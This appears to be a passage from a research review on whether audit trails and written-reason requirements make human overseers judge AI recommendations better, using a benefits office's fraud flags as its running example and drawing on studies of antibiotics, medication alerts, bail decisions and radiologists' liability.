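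Less money went missing in the villages that expected an audit, though a good deal still did. All the villages had to account for their spending, so record-keeping was much the same everywhere while the review varied. Encouraging more villagers to help monitor the project had little effect on average. The audits also seem to have shifted some misconduct into hiring, since officials in the villages that expected an audit gave more of the paid work to relatives. An overseer who knows that reviewers check one field in a decision record could similarly take care over that field and neglect other things.

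Pomeranz's 2015 study of value-added tax in Chile is the best evidence that a record can deter people before anyone reads it. A firm pays this tax on its sales but can deduct the tax it has paid on its purchases, so it wants an invoice when it buys something. The invoice leaves both firms with a record of the sale, so the seller takes a risk by hiding it. Consumers can't deduct the tax and have little reason to keep receipts, so the paper trail often ends with sales to them.

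Pomeranz had the tax authority send letters to randomly chosen firms warning them of closer scrutiny. The firms mainly changed their reported sales to consumers, where the paper trail was weak. Their reported sales to other firms changed less, as one would expect if invoices had already discouraged most cheating there. In a second experiment, the authority told some firms suspected of evasion that it was about to audit them, and their suppliers then paid more tax. The suppliers presumably realised that an audit of their customer would reveal their own invoices.

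This seriously challenges the view that records serve only to reconstruct events later, because it suggests that a record can affect what people do merely because someone might check it. However, the experiment assigned the letters at random, not the paper trails, and sales to consumers differ from sales between firms in other ways too. Invoices also differ from most audit trails because a second party holds a copy and has a financial reason to produce it. The benefits office keeps its log on its own server. The log would be more like an invoice if each claimant automatically received the caseworker's recorded reason and could compare it with their own payslips.

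### What larger reviews of workplaces add

Ravid and colleagues combined many studies in a meta-analysis of electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record and assess what employees do. They found no sign that monitoring improves performance on average, and they found somewhat more stress among the people monitored. The average covers very different arrangements, from software that counts keystrokes to recordings that supervisors use for coaching, so it doesn't contradict the truck study. But it does make it hard to argue that monitoring generally improves work.

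In health care, "audit and feedback" means measuring what professionals do, comparing it with a standard and telling them the result. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has reviewed the randomised trials several times. On average, audit and feedback improves professional practice, but the effect is usually small and varies widely between trials. The 75-point jump in the intensive care unit looks exceptional by comparison. This is another reason to think the training, the new definition or something else about that ward contributed.

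These trials usually introduce measurement and feedback together and compare the combination with ordinary practice. They are therefore useful evidence for an office that plans to read its log and discuss it with staff, but of little use to one that plans only to keep a log. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the protocol for a randomised trial, also notes that few such trials have tested body-worn cameras at work outside policing.

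### How much of this carries over to judging an AI's advice

In most of these workplaces, people already knew what they ought to do. The nurses, at least those who understood the rule, had to clean their hands, the drivers had to fasten a belt, the hospital employees had to leave a file closed, and the village officials had to not take the money. More effort or honesty was enough to do these things, whereas recognising a false fraud flag also takes skill and information.

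The hand hygiene study is therefore a fair guide to whether feedback can get caseworkers to open the payslips, but a poor one to whether they will spot the duplicate. The email trial has a similar limit. It used a real software log and real employees, but the right decision was always not to open the record. The tax and road studies concern people who gain money by misreporting. An overseer who accepts a bad recommendation to save time also gains, but much less, and often without realising that anything is wrong.

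Police work is closer to AI oversight in some respects. Officers make quick judgments with incomplete information, and whether a use of force was justified is often hard to say afterwards. But the person they are dealing with may also react to the camera, and the officers' own choices affect what there is to record. Driving requires attention over long stretches when nothing happens, much like monitoring a system that is usually right. But the raters could recognise a risky manoeuvre on the video without knowing anything the driver didn't.

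None of the trials measured sensitivity and criterion. Police who used less force might have avoided unnecessary violence or failed to act when they should have, and the counts don't separate the two. The table lists what each study added to the record, starting with those that added least.

| Study | What the record held | Who read it | What could follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokum and colleagues, police in Washington | Video of encounters | Article does not report how much anyone watched | Use in complaints and investigations | No detectable change in force or complaints |
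| Ariel and colleagues, police in Rialto | Video of encounters during some shifts | Not a separate part of the test | Use in complaints and investigations | 8 uses of force with cameras, 17 without; no significant difference in complaints between shifts |
| Pomeranz, firms in Chile | Invoices for sales between firms | Tax authority, if it chose to check | Tax demands and penalties | Warnings changed reporting less where a paper trail existed |
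| Bell and colleagues, lights only | Video of sudden movements | Supplier's raters; drivers saw only the lights | A flashing light | No significant gain over control sites |
| Bell and colleagues, coaching and lights | Video of sudden movements | Supplier's raters and supervisors | A private talk; other consequences unknown | Odds of risky driving about half of what control sites would predict |
| Armellino and colleagues, intensive care | Video of sinks and dispensers | Remote auditors; managers saw group scores | A public group score and pressure from managers | Hand hygiene rose from 6.5% to 81.6%, with no control group |
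| Jiang and colleagues, hospital staff | Log of opened patient files | Monitoring system, with later verification | An immediate email; discipline only after the trial | 2% reoffended with the email, 40% without |
| Olken, village roads in Indonesia | Accounts of project spending | Government auditors, with certainty in some villages | Exposure and possible sanctions | Less missing money when officials expected an audit |

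## Requiring a written reason for a decision

Software can write most of a decision record without the overseer doing anything. A stricter kind of record requires the overseer to enter a reason before the decision goes through, as the caseworker did with "Duplicate payslip, employer changed payroll firm". Unlike an automatic log entry, this interrupts people while they can still change their minds. It also gives later readers an explanation they can question.

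### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested such a requirement on 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They studied visits for influenza, acute bronchitis and other respiratory infections for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. All the clinicians received some education on the guidelines. In a factorial design, which tests several measures alone and in combination, the researchers then randomly assigned each practice to none, some or all of these for 18 months:

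- *Accountable justification.* Clinicians who ordered an antibiotic had to deal with a request for a written reason.
- *Suggested alternatives.* The software offered other treatments but did not ask for a reason.
- *Peer comparison.* Clinicians got emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who gave the fewest inappropriate antibiotics.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes the justification prompt used in a pilot of the same measures. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert showed a short statement of the guideline and a space for a reason. It warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the clinician left the space blank, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was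 given". A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to give a reason, and that sentence wasn't added to the record.

The table shows how often clinicians in the main trial prescribed antibiotics at these visits.

| | At the start | After 18 months | Change beyond the control group's, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
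| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to +0.1) |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the justification group and 11 in the control group, so the effect of the prompt was the difference of 7 points. Without a control group, the prompt would have looked more than twice as effective as it was. The effect was still large, because the justification group would have ended at about 12% instead of 5.2% if it had followed the same trend as the control group.

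The trial tested a demand for a reason that colleagues could read, combined with a reminder of the guideline and a little extra work. Any of these could have produced the effect. The trial did not compare having a record with having none, because all the practices recorded their prescriptions electronically. The suggested alternatives also interrupted clinicians but did not ask for a reason. Their estimated effect was only 2 points smaller, though it was not statistically significant. The written reason may therefore have added less than the headline result suggests.

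A prompt that discourages antibiotics could also lead clinicians to withhold them from patients who need them. The main outcome covered only visits where an antibiotic was inappropriate, so the researchers also counted return visits for possible bacterial infections within 30 days. These visits were rare, but they were more common among patients whose clinicians got both the justification prompt and the peer comparison than in the control group. This raises the possibility that some of the improvement came with harm to patients, though it doesn't show that the prompt alone caused harm.

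#### The pilot and the year after the prompts stopped

The pilot, in which Persell and colleagues randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, found no benefit from the justification prompt. The odds of an inappropriate prescription were almost the same with the prompt as without it (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29). The interval is wide because the clinicians wrote only 46 such prescriptions during the year, so the pilot could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the main trial.

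Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all the clinicians in the pilot. Persell and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have changed because they knew researchers were observing them, or because they influenced one another. If observation was the cause, the drop would support the idea that people decide more carefully when someone is watching. But the clinicians had also just completed a course on the guidelines, and the pilot can't separate the effect of the course from that of observation.

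In *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed the main trial's practices for another 12 months after switching off the prompts and emails. Inappropriate prescribing in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over that year, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In the control group it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

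Prescribing also rose in the peer comparison group, from 4.8% to 6.3%, but stayed significantly below the control group's rate. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves as professionals. The clinicians' prescriptions still went into the same electronic records. If the prompts had taught them a lasting habit, or if the record alone had kept them careful, prescribing should not have risen so much after the prompts stopped.

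### Meaningless reasons for overriding medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, and often requires them to give a reason for overriding a warning. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two and a half years of such alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts (95.2%), or about 4,500 a day.

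The software required doctors to choose a reason from a menu and then offered a space for free text. For 38% of overrides, they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected". For another 43%, they chose "Physician Approved Override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. They entered free text for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

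These records would be of little use to an investigator, but the decisions behind them were often sound. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. Rare kinds of alert were heavily overrepresented in this sample, so 79% is not an estimate for all the hospitals' overrides. The pharmacists approved 32 of 37 overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but only 16 of 37 overrides of new drug allergy alerts. An auditor who read only the stated reasons would struggle to tell the harmless overrides from the dangerous ones.

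Reasons that read well can have the same problem. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, reports that the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", which clinicians gave for 218 of 496 overrides. This is a promise, and the entry can't show whether the clinician kept it. Clinicians chose "other" for 98 overrides and explained only 18 of them. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate.

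These studies show that a compulsory field can't guarantee an explanation. They don't show that asking for a reason failed to improve decisions, because they had no comparison group of doctors who could override without giving one. The override rate might have been even higher without the requirement.

High override rates are also common elsewhere. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts, and it cites earlier studies with rates from 58% to 96%. A systematic review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, attributes much of the overriding to the volume of alerts. Doctors who see too many irrelevant warnings start to override the relevant ones too. The review recommends raising the threshold for an alert and regularly updating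 the system.

### Judges who had to explain a departure from a risk score

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 put judges in a position closer to that of an AI overseer, because it required them to give a reason when they departed from an algorithm-based recommendation. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The algorithm was a checklist that added up points for factors such as earlier failures to appear in court. A court employee told the judge by phone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk, and the judge decided within minutes.

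Judges could already hear these risk levels before the law changed. The new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who departed from this recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words to the court employee, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright could use their cases as a comparison.

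Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants. For cases just below the high-risk cut-off, Albright estimates a smaller rise of 7.6 points, from 16%. Some judges may not have heard the risk levels before the law required judges to consider them. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to 6.2 points.

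So judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright attributes this to the recommendation shielding judges from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. But judges may have followed the recommendation just because that was easier than explaining why they disagreed. The recommendation and the requirement to give a reason took effect at the same time, so the study can't show what the requirement contributed.

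If so, the inconvenience was small, because judges still departed from the recommendation most of the time. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median Kentucky judge followed the recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail in only 37% of cases. The share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%.

The initial change also faded. Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, said in The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". More than half of the initial rise in release without bail had disappeared by early 2016. Judges may have learned that two words on the phone were enough and that there were no consequences afterwards. The decline could also have other causes, since Kentucky changed its algorithm during those years.

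Albright also found that Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges who handled more cases with Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. A reviewer couldn't learn much about this from a list of decisions marked "flight risk". They would need to compare how often judges departed from the recommendation in similar cases.

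### When a written reason is likely to help

These requirements had very different results, and three of the differences between them seem important.

| | Antibiotic trial | Hospital alerts in Riyadh | Bail in Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often someone had to give a reason | Only when ordering an antibiotic for a respiratory infection | About 4,500 times a day across two hospitals | Whenever a judge departed from the recommendation |
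| Who would see or hear it | Other clinicians who opened the patient's record | No particular reader reported | A court employee on the phone |
| Whether the right answer was known | Usually, from guidelines | Varied by alert; many overrides were appropriate | Usually not |
| Result | 7 points less inappropriate prescribing than the control trend | Mostly uninformative reasons; effect on decisions unknown | More release without bail at first, then a partial return to old habits |

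How often people must give a reason matters because writing one takes effort, and people find ways to save effort on a task they do all day. The antibiotic trial counted 16,959 relevant visits over 18 months, which is less than one per clinician per week, few enough that a clinician can write an honest sentence each time. In the Riyadh hospitals, by contrast, inpatient orders produced more than three alerts for every medicine. A single prescription for nine milligrams of warfarin could set off several duplicate-drug alerts if the doctor combined tablets of different strengths.

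People have more reason to care about what they write when others can see it. The antibiotic prompt told clinicians in advance that colleagues could read their reasons, and that leaving the space blank would put an embarrassing sentence in the chart. This covers two steps of the six-step chain, an expected reader and a possible consequence. Nobody in the trial got the same prompt with their reasons kept private, so visibility is a plausible but unproven explanation for the prompt's success.

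Requiring a reason also helps more when the people who design the prompt know which choice is usually wrong. The antibiotic prompt could include the relevant guideline, and Persell and colleagues turned the prompt off for patients with chronic conditions to which the guideline might not apply. A clinician who couldn't think of a good reason had therefore probably made a mistake. In bail decisions, though, a judge who can't express a doubt in a few words might still be right. Albright points out that feedback on these decisions is also one-sided, because a detained person has no chance to show that release would have been safe.

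Fraud flags are more like bail decisions than antibiotic prescriptions, because the office may know that 95% of flags are correct but not whether a particular one is. The prompt can still ask for specific evidence, such as which document supports the second income. A caseworker would have to open the file to answer that honestly, but could easily answer "reason for decision" with a stock phrase.

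### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many organisations would find it natural to ask for a reason only when an overseer overrides the AI, since agreement seems to need no explanation. That makes agreeing less work than overriding.

Suppose a caseworker has looked at a flag and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is wrong. Getting the decision right is worth V to the caseworker, and writing a reason costs k, in the same unit. Accepting the flag has an expected value of (1 − p)V. Rejecting it has an expected value of pV − k. Rejecting is therefore the better choice only if

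p > ½ + k ÷ (2V)

A caseworker who doesn't have to write a reason rejects any flag that is more likely wrong than right. Suppose they must write a reason to reject a flag, where V is the value they place on a correct decision and k is the effort of writing, measured on the same scale. If V is 40 and k is 8, they reject a flag only if they are more than 60% sure it is wrong. If k is 16, they must be more than 70% sure, and if k equals V, they never reject a flag. These numbers are invented, and a conscientious caseworker may have a much larger V, which would make k matter less.

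The requirement therefore raises the caseworker's criterion, and it improves sensitivity only if having to write makes them examine the evidence better.

Asking for a reason for every decision removes the difference, because k then applies to both choices and cancels out, but it takes caseworkers more time. Suppose the office handles 2,000 flags a week, caseworkers reject 10% of them, and each reason takes 30 seconds to write.

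| Which decisions need a reason | Certainty needed to reject a flag (V = 40, k = 8) | Writing time per week |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | More than 60% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Every decision | More than 50% | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| A random 10% of decisions | More than 50% | 1 hour 40 minutes |

On these assumptions, asking for reasons on a random sample of claims takes no more time than asking only about overrides, and it doesn't favour agreeing with the AI. The software would have to select the claims before caseworkers decide, and require a reason whichever choice they make. Otherwise, caseworkers could avoid giving a reason by changing their answer. If they learn that a claim is in the sample only after clicking "accept" or "reject", but before the decision takes effect, they can't limit their care to the sampled claims.

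Sampling would make later investigations harder, because 90% of overrides would have no written reason. An office that wants a reason for every override could also require one for a sample of acceptances, but overriding would still take more work on average. With a 10% sample of acceptances, the caseworker in the example would need to be more than 59% sure, only slightly less than 60%.

Requiring a reason for both decisions also doesn't guarantee equal effort. A caseworker can justify accepting a flag by copying the AI's explanation from the screen, but has to write their own argument to reject it. If giving a reason takes 2 units of effort for an acceptance and 8 for an override, the threshold is 57.5%, so requiring both reasons removes only a quarter of the original shift. A question that takes about the same work either way, such as which payslip the caseworker relied on, would come closer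 to removing the shift.

An office might want to make one choice harder than the other. The antibiotic prompt did this by requiring an explanation for going ahead with the order but not for cancelling it. If an AI is right much more often than its overseers, making overrides harder could increase the number of correct decisions. But it would also discourage overseers from stepping in when the AI is wrong, which is what the office employs them to do.

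Alternatively, the office could require a reason for the action that can do the most harm, whatever the AI recommends. A caseworker would then have to explain every suspended payment, even when the AI had flagged the claim. That would protect honest claimants from careless suspensions, but caseworkers would probably also let more fraudulent claims through.

The antibiotic trial doesn't show which of these rules would work best with AI advice, because its clinicians weren't judging an AI's recommendations. Alshehri and colleagues' writing programme asked students to justify both accepting and rejecting an AI's suggestions, but it combined this with teaching. A direct test would give every overseer the same advice and training, and vary only which decisions need a reason.

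## How a record can make decisions worse

Having to write a reason only for overrides can discourage them because writing takes effort. Blame can discourage overrides too. Suppose a caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that a fraud flag is wrong. They expect a loss of Lo, such as a reprimand or a lawsuit, if they override a flag that turns out to be right, and a loss of La if they accept one that turns out to be wrong. Overriding then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × Lo, and accepting has an expected loss of p × La. A caseworker who only wants to avoid blame should therefore override only if

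p > Lo ÷ (Lo + La)

If the losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If Lo is three times La, the threshold is 75%, so a caseworker who is 70% sure that a claimant is honest will still suspend the payment.

A record that shows what the AI advised can raise Lo, because a manager who looks into a fraudulent claim can see that the caseworker paid it after a warning, not just that they paid it. The same record might lower La, because a caseworker who wrongly suspended a payment can point to the score. It could also raise La, for instance by showing that the caseworker accepted the flag after four seconds. The effect on the threshold depends on what the overseer thinks a reader of the record will blame them for.

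### More wrong decisions behind a better-looking log

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive a threshold of the same form for a judge who loses more from a mistake made against an algorithm's advice than from the same mistake made with its support. One possible reason they give for this extra loss is that the decision-maker wants to avoid audits.

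In one of their examples, the judge and the algorithm each score a defendant from 0 to 1, using different evidence. The defendant will offend if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The algorithm advises jail when its score is above one half, and the judge sees the advice but not the score. The table applies their formulas to 1,600 defendants whom the algorithm advises jailing. In the first column, wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing a defendant are equally bad for the judge. In the second, a wrongful release against the advice is three times as bad.

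| | Equal losses | Triple loss for a mistaken release |
|---|---|---|
| Released against the advice | 400 | 200 |
| Released by mistake | 100 | 25 |
| Jailed by mistake | 100 | 225 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 200 | 250 |

The judge makes 50 more wrong decisions, all in cases where the judge followed the advice. An auditor who checked only the overrides would see an improvement, because the share of overrides that are mistaken falls from 25% to 12.5%.

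In this model, the extra loss makes no difference when the judge is certain and matters most when the evidence is unclear. It can do enough harm that the judge would decide better without advice. As a partial remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that the judge has nothing to contradict.

The model assumes the judge uses private evidence well. If overseers mostly override for bad reasons, discouraging them could improve decisions. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, cites a study of a bail court in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *Man and machine* lists several studies that found frequent overrides, so fear of blame evidently doesn't stop judges from disagreeing with algorithms.

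### Whether people blame a mistaken override more

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the worry about blame in two survey experiments with American adults. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison.

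In the first experiment, which pooled samples of 923 and 1,842 people, participants blamed the judge more when an algorithm had given advice than when the judge decided alone. Blame was higher by about 6% of the scale when the judge ignored advice to imprison the driver, and by about 9% when the judge followed advice to give probation. The difference between these two cases was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that people blame a mistaken override more. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects.

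The second experiment, with 1,423 people, found smaller effects in the same direction, none of them significant. Participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more for disagreeing with the algorithm than those with the least trust did. Some participants also seemed to think that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up the job of judging.

These results count against the idea that an algorithm's advice protects judges from blame when they follow it and exposes them to blame when they don't. But participants only read about judges who released someone dangerous, so the results don't cover judges who jailed a harmless person on an algorithm's advice.

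#### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Studies of doctors give the worry more support. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which ordinary adults acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer and decided whether the radiologist was liable. Some read nothing about AI, some read that an AI had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it.

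According to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 65.2% of participants sided with the patient in the cancer case when there was no AI, compared with 63.5% when the AI had also missed the cancer and 78.7% when the AI had found it. Agreeing with the AI barely lowered the radiologist's chance of being found liable, but disagreeing raised it by about a fifth. If Lo and La had been equal before, raising Lo by a fifth would move the override threshold from 50% to about 55%.

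Telling jurors how often the AI's alarms are false reduced the effect. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, but 48.8% did when they also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, which was not significantly different from the result without AI. An audit trail that stored the AI's known error rate next to each recommendation might therefore protect an overseer who had good reason to doubt the recommendation.

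How the radiologist visibly used the AI also affects jurors' verdicts. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later mock-jury study in which the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding and suffered irreversible injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty after reading the scan once, with the AI's result. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, which let jurors see an independent judgment, even though it was wrong.

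Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American adults, German adults and German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. The doctor had chosen either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, with or against an AI's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Comparing ratings for the same dose separates the effect of disagreeing with the AI from that of departing from usual medical practice.

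| | Nonstandard dose: with AI's advice → against it | Standard dose: with AI's advice → against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.16 → 4.74 | 5.45 → 5.03 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.07 → 5.31 | 6.03 → 5.79 |
| 1,358 German adults | 4.80 → 4.73 | 5.24 → 4.94 |

The article gives the first rating by German physicians as 60.07, evidently a misprint. Every group gave lower ratings when the doctor went against the AI, although the difference was not significant for German physicians judging the standard dose or German adults judging the nonstandard one. The German physicians' ratings matter most here because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They judged a doctor most harshly for choosing the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice.

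The penalty for ignoring advice may not be specific to AI. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished more when the selfish person had ignored advice to be generous, and less when that person had followed advice to be selfish. The punishment was about the same whether the advice came from a person or an AI. A record of a colleague's advice might therefore discourage disagreement as much as a record of an AI's advice.

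These experiments suggest that people often blame a mistaken override more, but usually not several times more. They don't show how much blame overseers expect, which is what affects their decisions. A caseworker who has seen one colleague disciplined for paying a fraudulent claim may expect a much higher Lo than a jury would impose.

### Radiologists who thought the AI's result would stay on file

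An earlier experiment with radiologists came closer to testing an audit trail than anything found in the December search of arXiv, which didn't cover medical journals. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, they saw results presented as an AI's, but the researchers had chosen these results and made 12 of them wrong.

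The radiologists heard in one session that the AI's results would not be saved, and in another that they would be. The table shows how often they made the wrong decision about a follow-up scan when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | AI result not saved | AI result saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrongly reported an abnormality (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| AI wrongly reported a normal X-ray (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

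The radiologists followed wrong AI advice slightly more often when they thought the advice would stay on file. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI looks safer when any disagreement will be recorded.

This is direct but thin evidence that a kept record can push professionals towards an AI's mistakes. The analysis included only five radiologists, so each percentage for false alarms is based on 40 judgments, and a difference of 5.5 points is about two judgments. Following the AI more would also have helped with the 78 X-rays on which it was right, so the results for wrong advice can't show whether the record made decisions worse overall. But the participants knew that nobody could sue them, so a record in a real patient file might have a stronger effect. According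 to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions already keep AI findings permanently on stored images, and over half of the breast imaging specialists who responded to a survey named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

In the last session, the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it reported an abnormality. Missed cancers fell to 20.7%, from 33.0% in the other session in which the results would be saved. Better information on the screen may therefore matter more than whether the hospital keeps the result. However, this session always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

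### Workers who trusted good advice too little

A record can also push people away from an AI. Almog paid 220 online workers to identify blurred images. They gave an answer, saw what an AI that was right 85% of the time recommended, and could then switch to the AI's answer. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half were told in advance that the researcher would also review how often they had switched and compare it with the average.

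The workers who expected this review switched to the AI's answer in 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% in the other group. Their final accuracy was also lower, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%. Their first answers were about as accurate as the other group's and took no longer, so the review doesn't seem to have made them look more carefully. Almog calculates that when they rejected advice because of the review, the answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time.

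This is stronger evidence of harm than the radiology experiment, because Almog assigned the review at random, registered the predictions in advance and measured accuracy over all 50 images. It also fits *Barriers to AI Adoption*, which found that visibility reduced workers' reliance on AI. The video call added no financial penalty, but 42 workers in the reviewed group said it made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 in the other group. An exploratory analysis found that the drop in AI use came mainly from workers who were not white. If the same were true in other settings, the same log would affect some staff much more than others.

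The radiologists leaned towards the AI and the online workers leaned away from it, but both may have been trying to look good to whoever would read the record. The radiologists may have worried that a lawyer would ask why they had ignored a warning, and the online workers that a researcher would think they had let the machine do the work. A caseworker might lean either way, depending on whether their manager complains more about missed fraud or about staff who click "accept" without thinking.

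### A committee that learned of its transcripts

In Prat's 2005 model, visible actions can lead to conformity. An expert of unknown ability makes decisions for a principal, such as an employer, who tries to work out how able the expert is. If the principal can see the expert's action but not its consequences, the expert is tempted to do what a capable person would be expected to do. This can mean ignoring private information that points the other way. Seeing the consequences lets the principal reward experts for being right.

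An audit trail often makes actions much easier to see than consequences. The benefits office can calculate each caseworker's override rate every Friday, but may not know for a year which claims were fraudulent. In the meantime, a caseworker with unusual but correct doubts looks much like a careless one. Prat's model doesn't imply that every record causes this problem, since a record that included the eventual outcome could reduce it.

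Hansen, McMahon and Prat tested these ideas on the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Staff had long recorded its meetings to help them write the minutes, and kept the transcripts. In 1993, members learned that the transcripts existed and that the Federal Reserve would publish them after a delay. The recordings didn't change, so the study tests the effect of knowing about a record and expecting people to read it.

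The researchers used software to sort what members said into topics. They compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with more experienced ones. After 1993, newer members covered more economic topics and referred more to data when they discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. When the discussion turned to how to set interest rates, they took less part in the back-and-forth and stayed closer to the chairman's themes, which suggests that they conformed more.

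Hansen and colleagues found that newer members gained influence over the topics others discussed, and took this to mean that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. But they measured only what members said and didn't test whether the committee chose better interest rates. They also studied only one committee and one change of policy, so anything else that affected newer members differently at the time could have contributed to the result.

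The equivalent in a benefits office would be caseworkers who read more of each file but object to the AI less often. An evaluator would judge the log a success if they measured only the time spent on each file, but a failure if they measured only disagreement.

### Ways around the record

People can also respond to a record by changing what goes into it. Researchers have measured some of these responses in other settings, but the harm they might do to AI oversight is mostly conjecture.

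An AI audit trail might lead caseworkers to move difficult conversations off the record. Two of them could agree in the corridor on how to handle a doubtful flag, then enter matching decisions that look independent. This is conjecture. The closest measurement comes from Olken's study of Indonesian villages, where the prospect of an audit seems to have shifted some misconduct into hiring.

Staff might write to satisfy an auditor instead of explaining what they thought. The study of medication alerts in Riyadh measured how uninformative compulsory reasons can be. Nobody has measured whether writing them distracts staff from the decision or only wastes a few seconds.

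Recording might also slow people down. Almog found no significant change in response times, although blurred images leave little to investigate. Reading every scan twice, as in the mock-jury study, would clearly take radiologists longer. It is still conjecture that an ordinary log slows overseers, or that the delay would harm the people waiting.

Finally, an overseer might check less carefully because there is a log, assuming an auditor will catch any mistake, and the auditor might assume the overseer has already checked. This too is a conjecture, though Gaube and colleagues found a similar gap between two human overseers when they applied their template to hiring.

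Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied when overseers feel responsible, but they didn't vary the record. Their 274 participants watched a delivery drone get into ten critical situations and chose an action each time. Software left them six, four, two or one action to choose from. In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible than everyone else, and felt that they knew less and had less influence on the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Although the one-action group felt least responsible, it made the best decisions in the first nine situations, because the software always left the correct action available.

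These results suggest that people can feel responsible even when their choices are quite limited, as long as they have a real alternative, but the results don't show that a log reduces responsibility. If caseworkers believed that any override would end their careers, the "reject" button might stop feeling like a real alternative, even though it still worked. The log would then record them as responsible for decisions they felt unable to change.

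### Whether the record or the review is to blame

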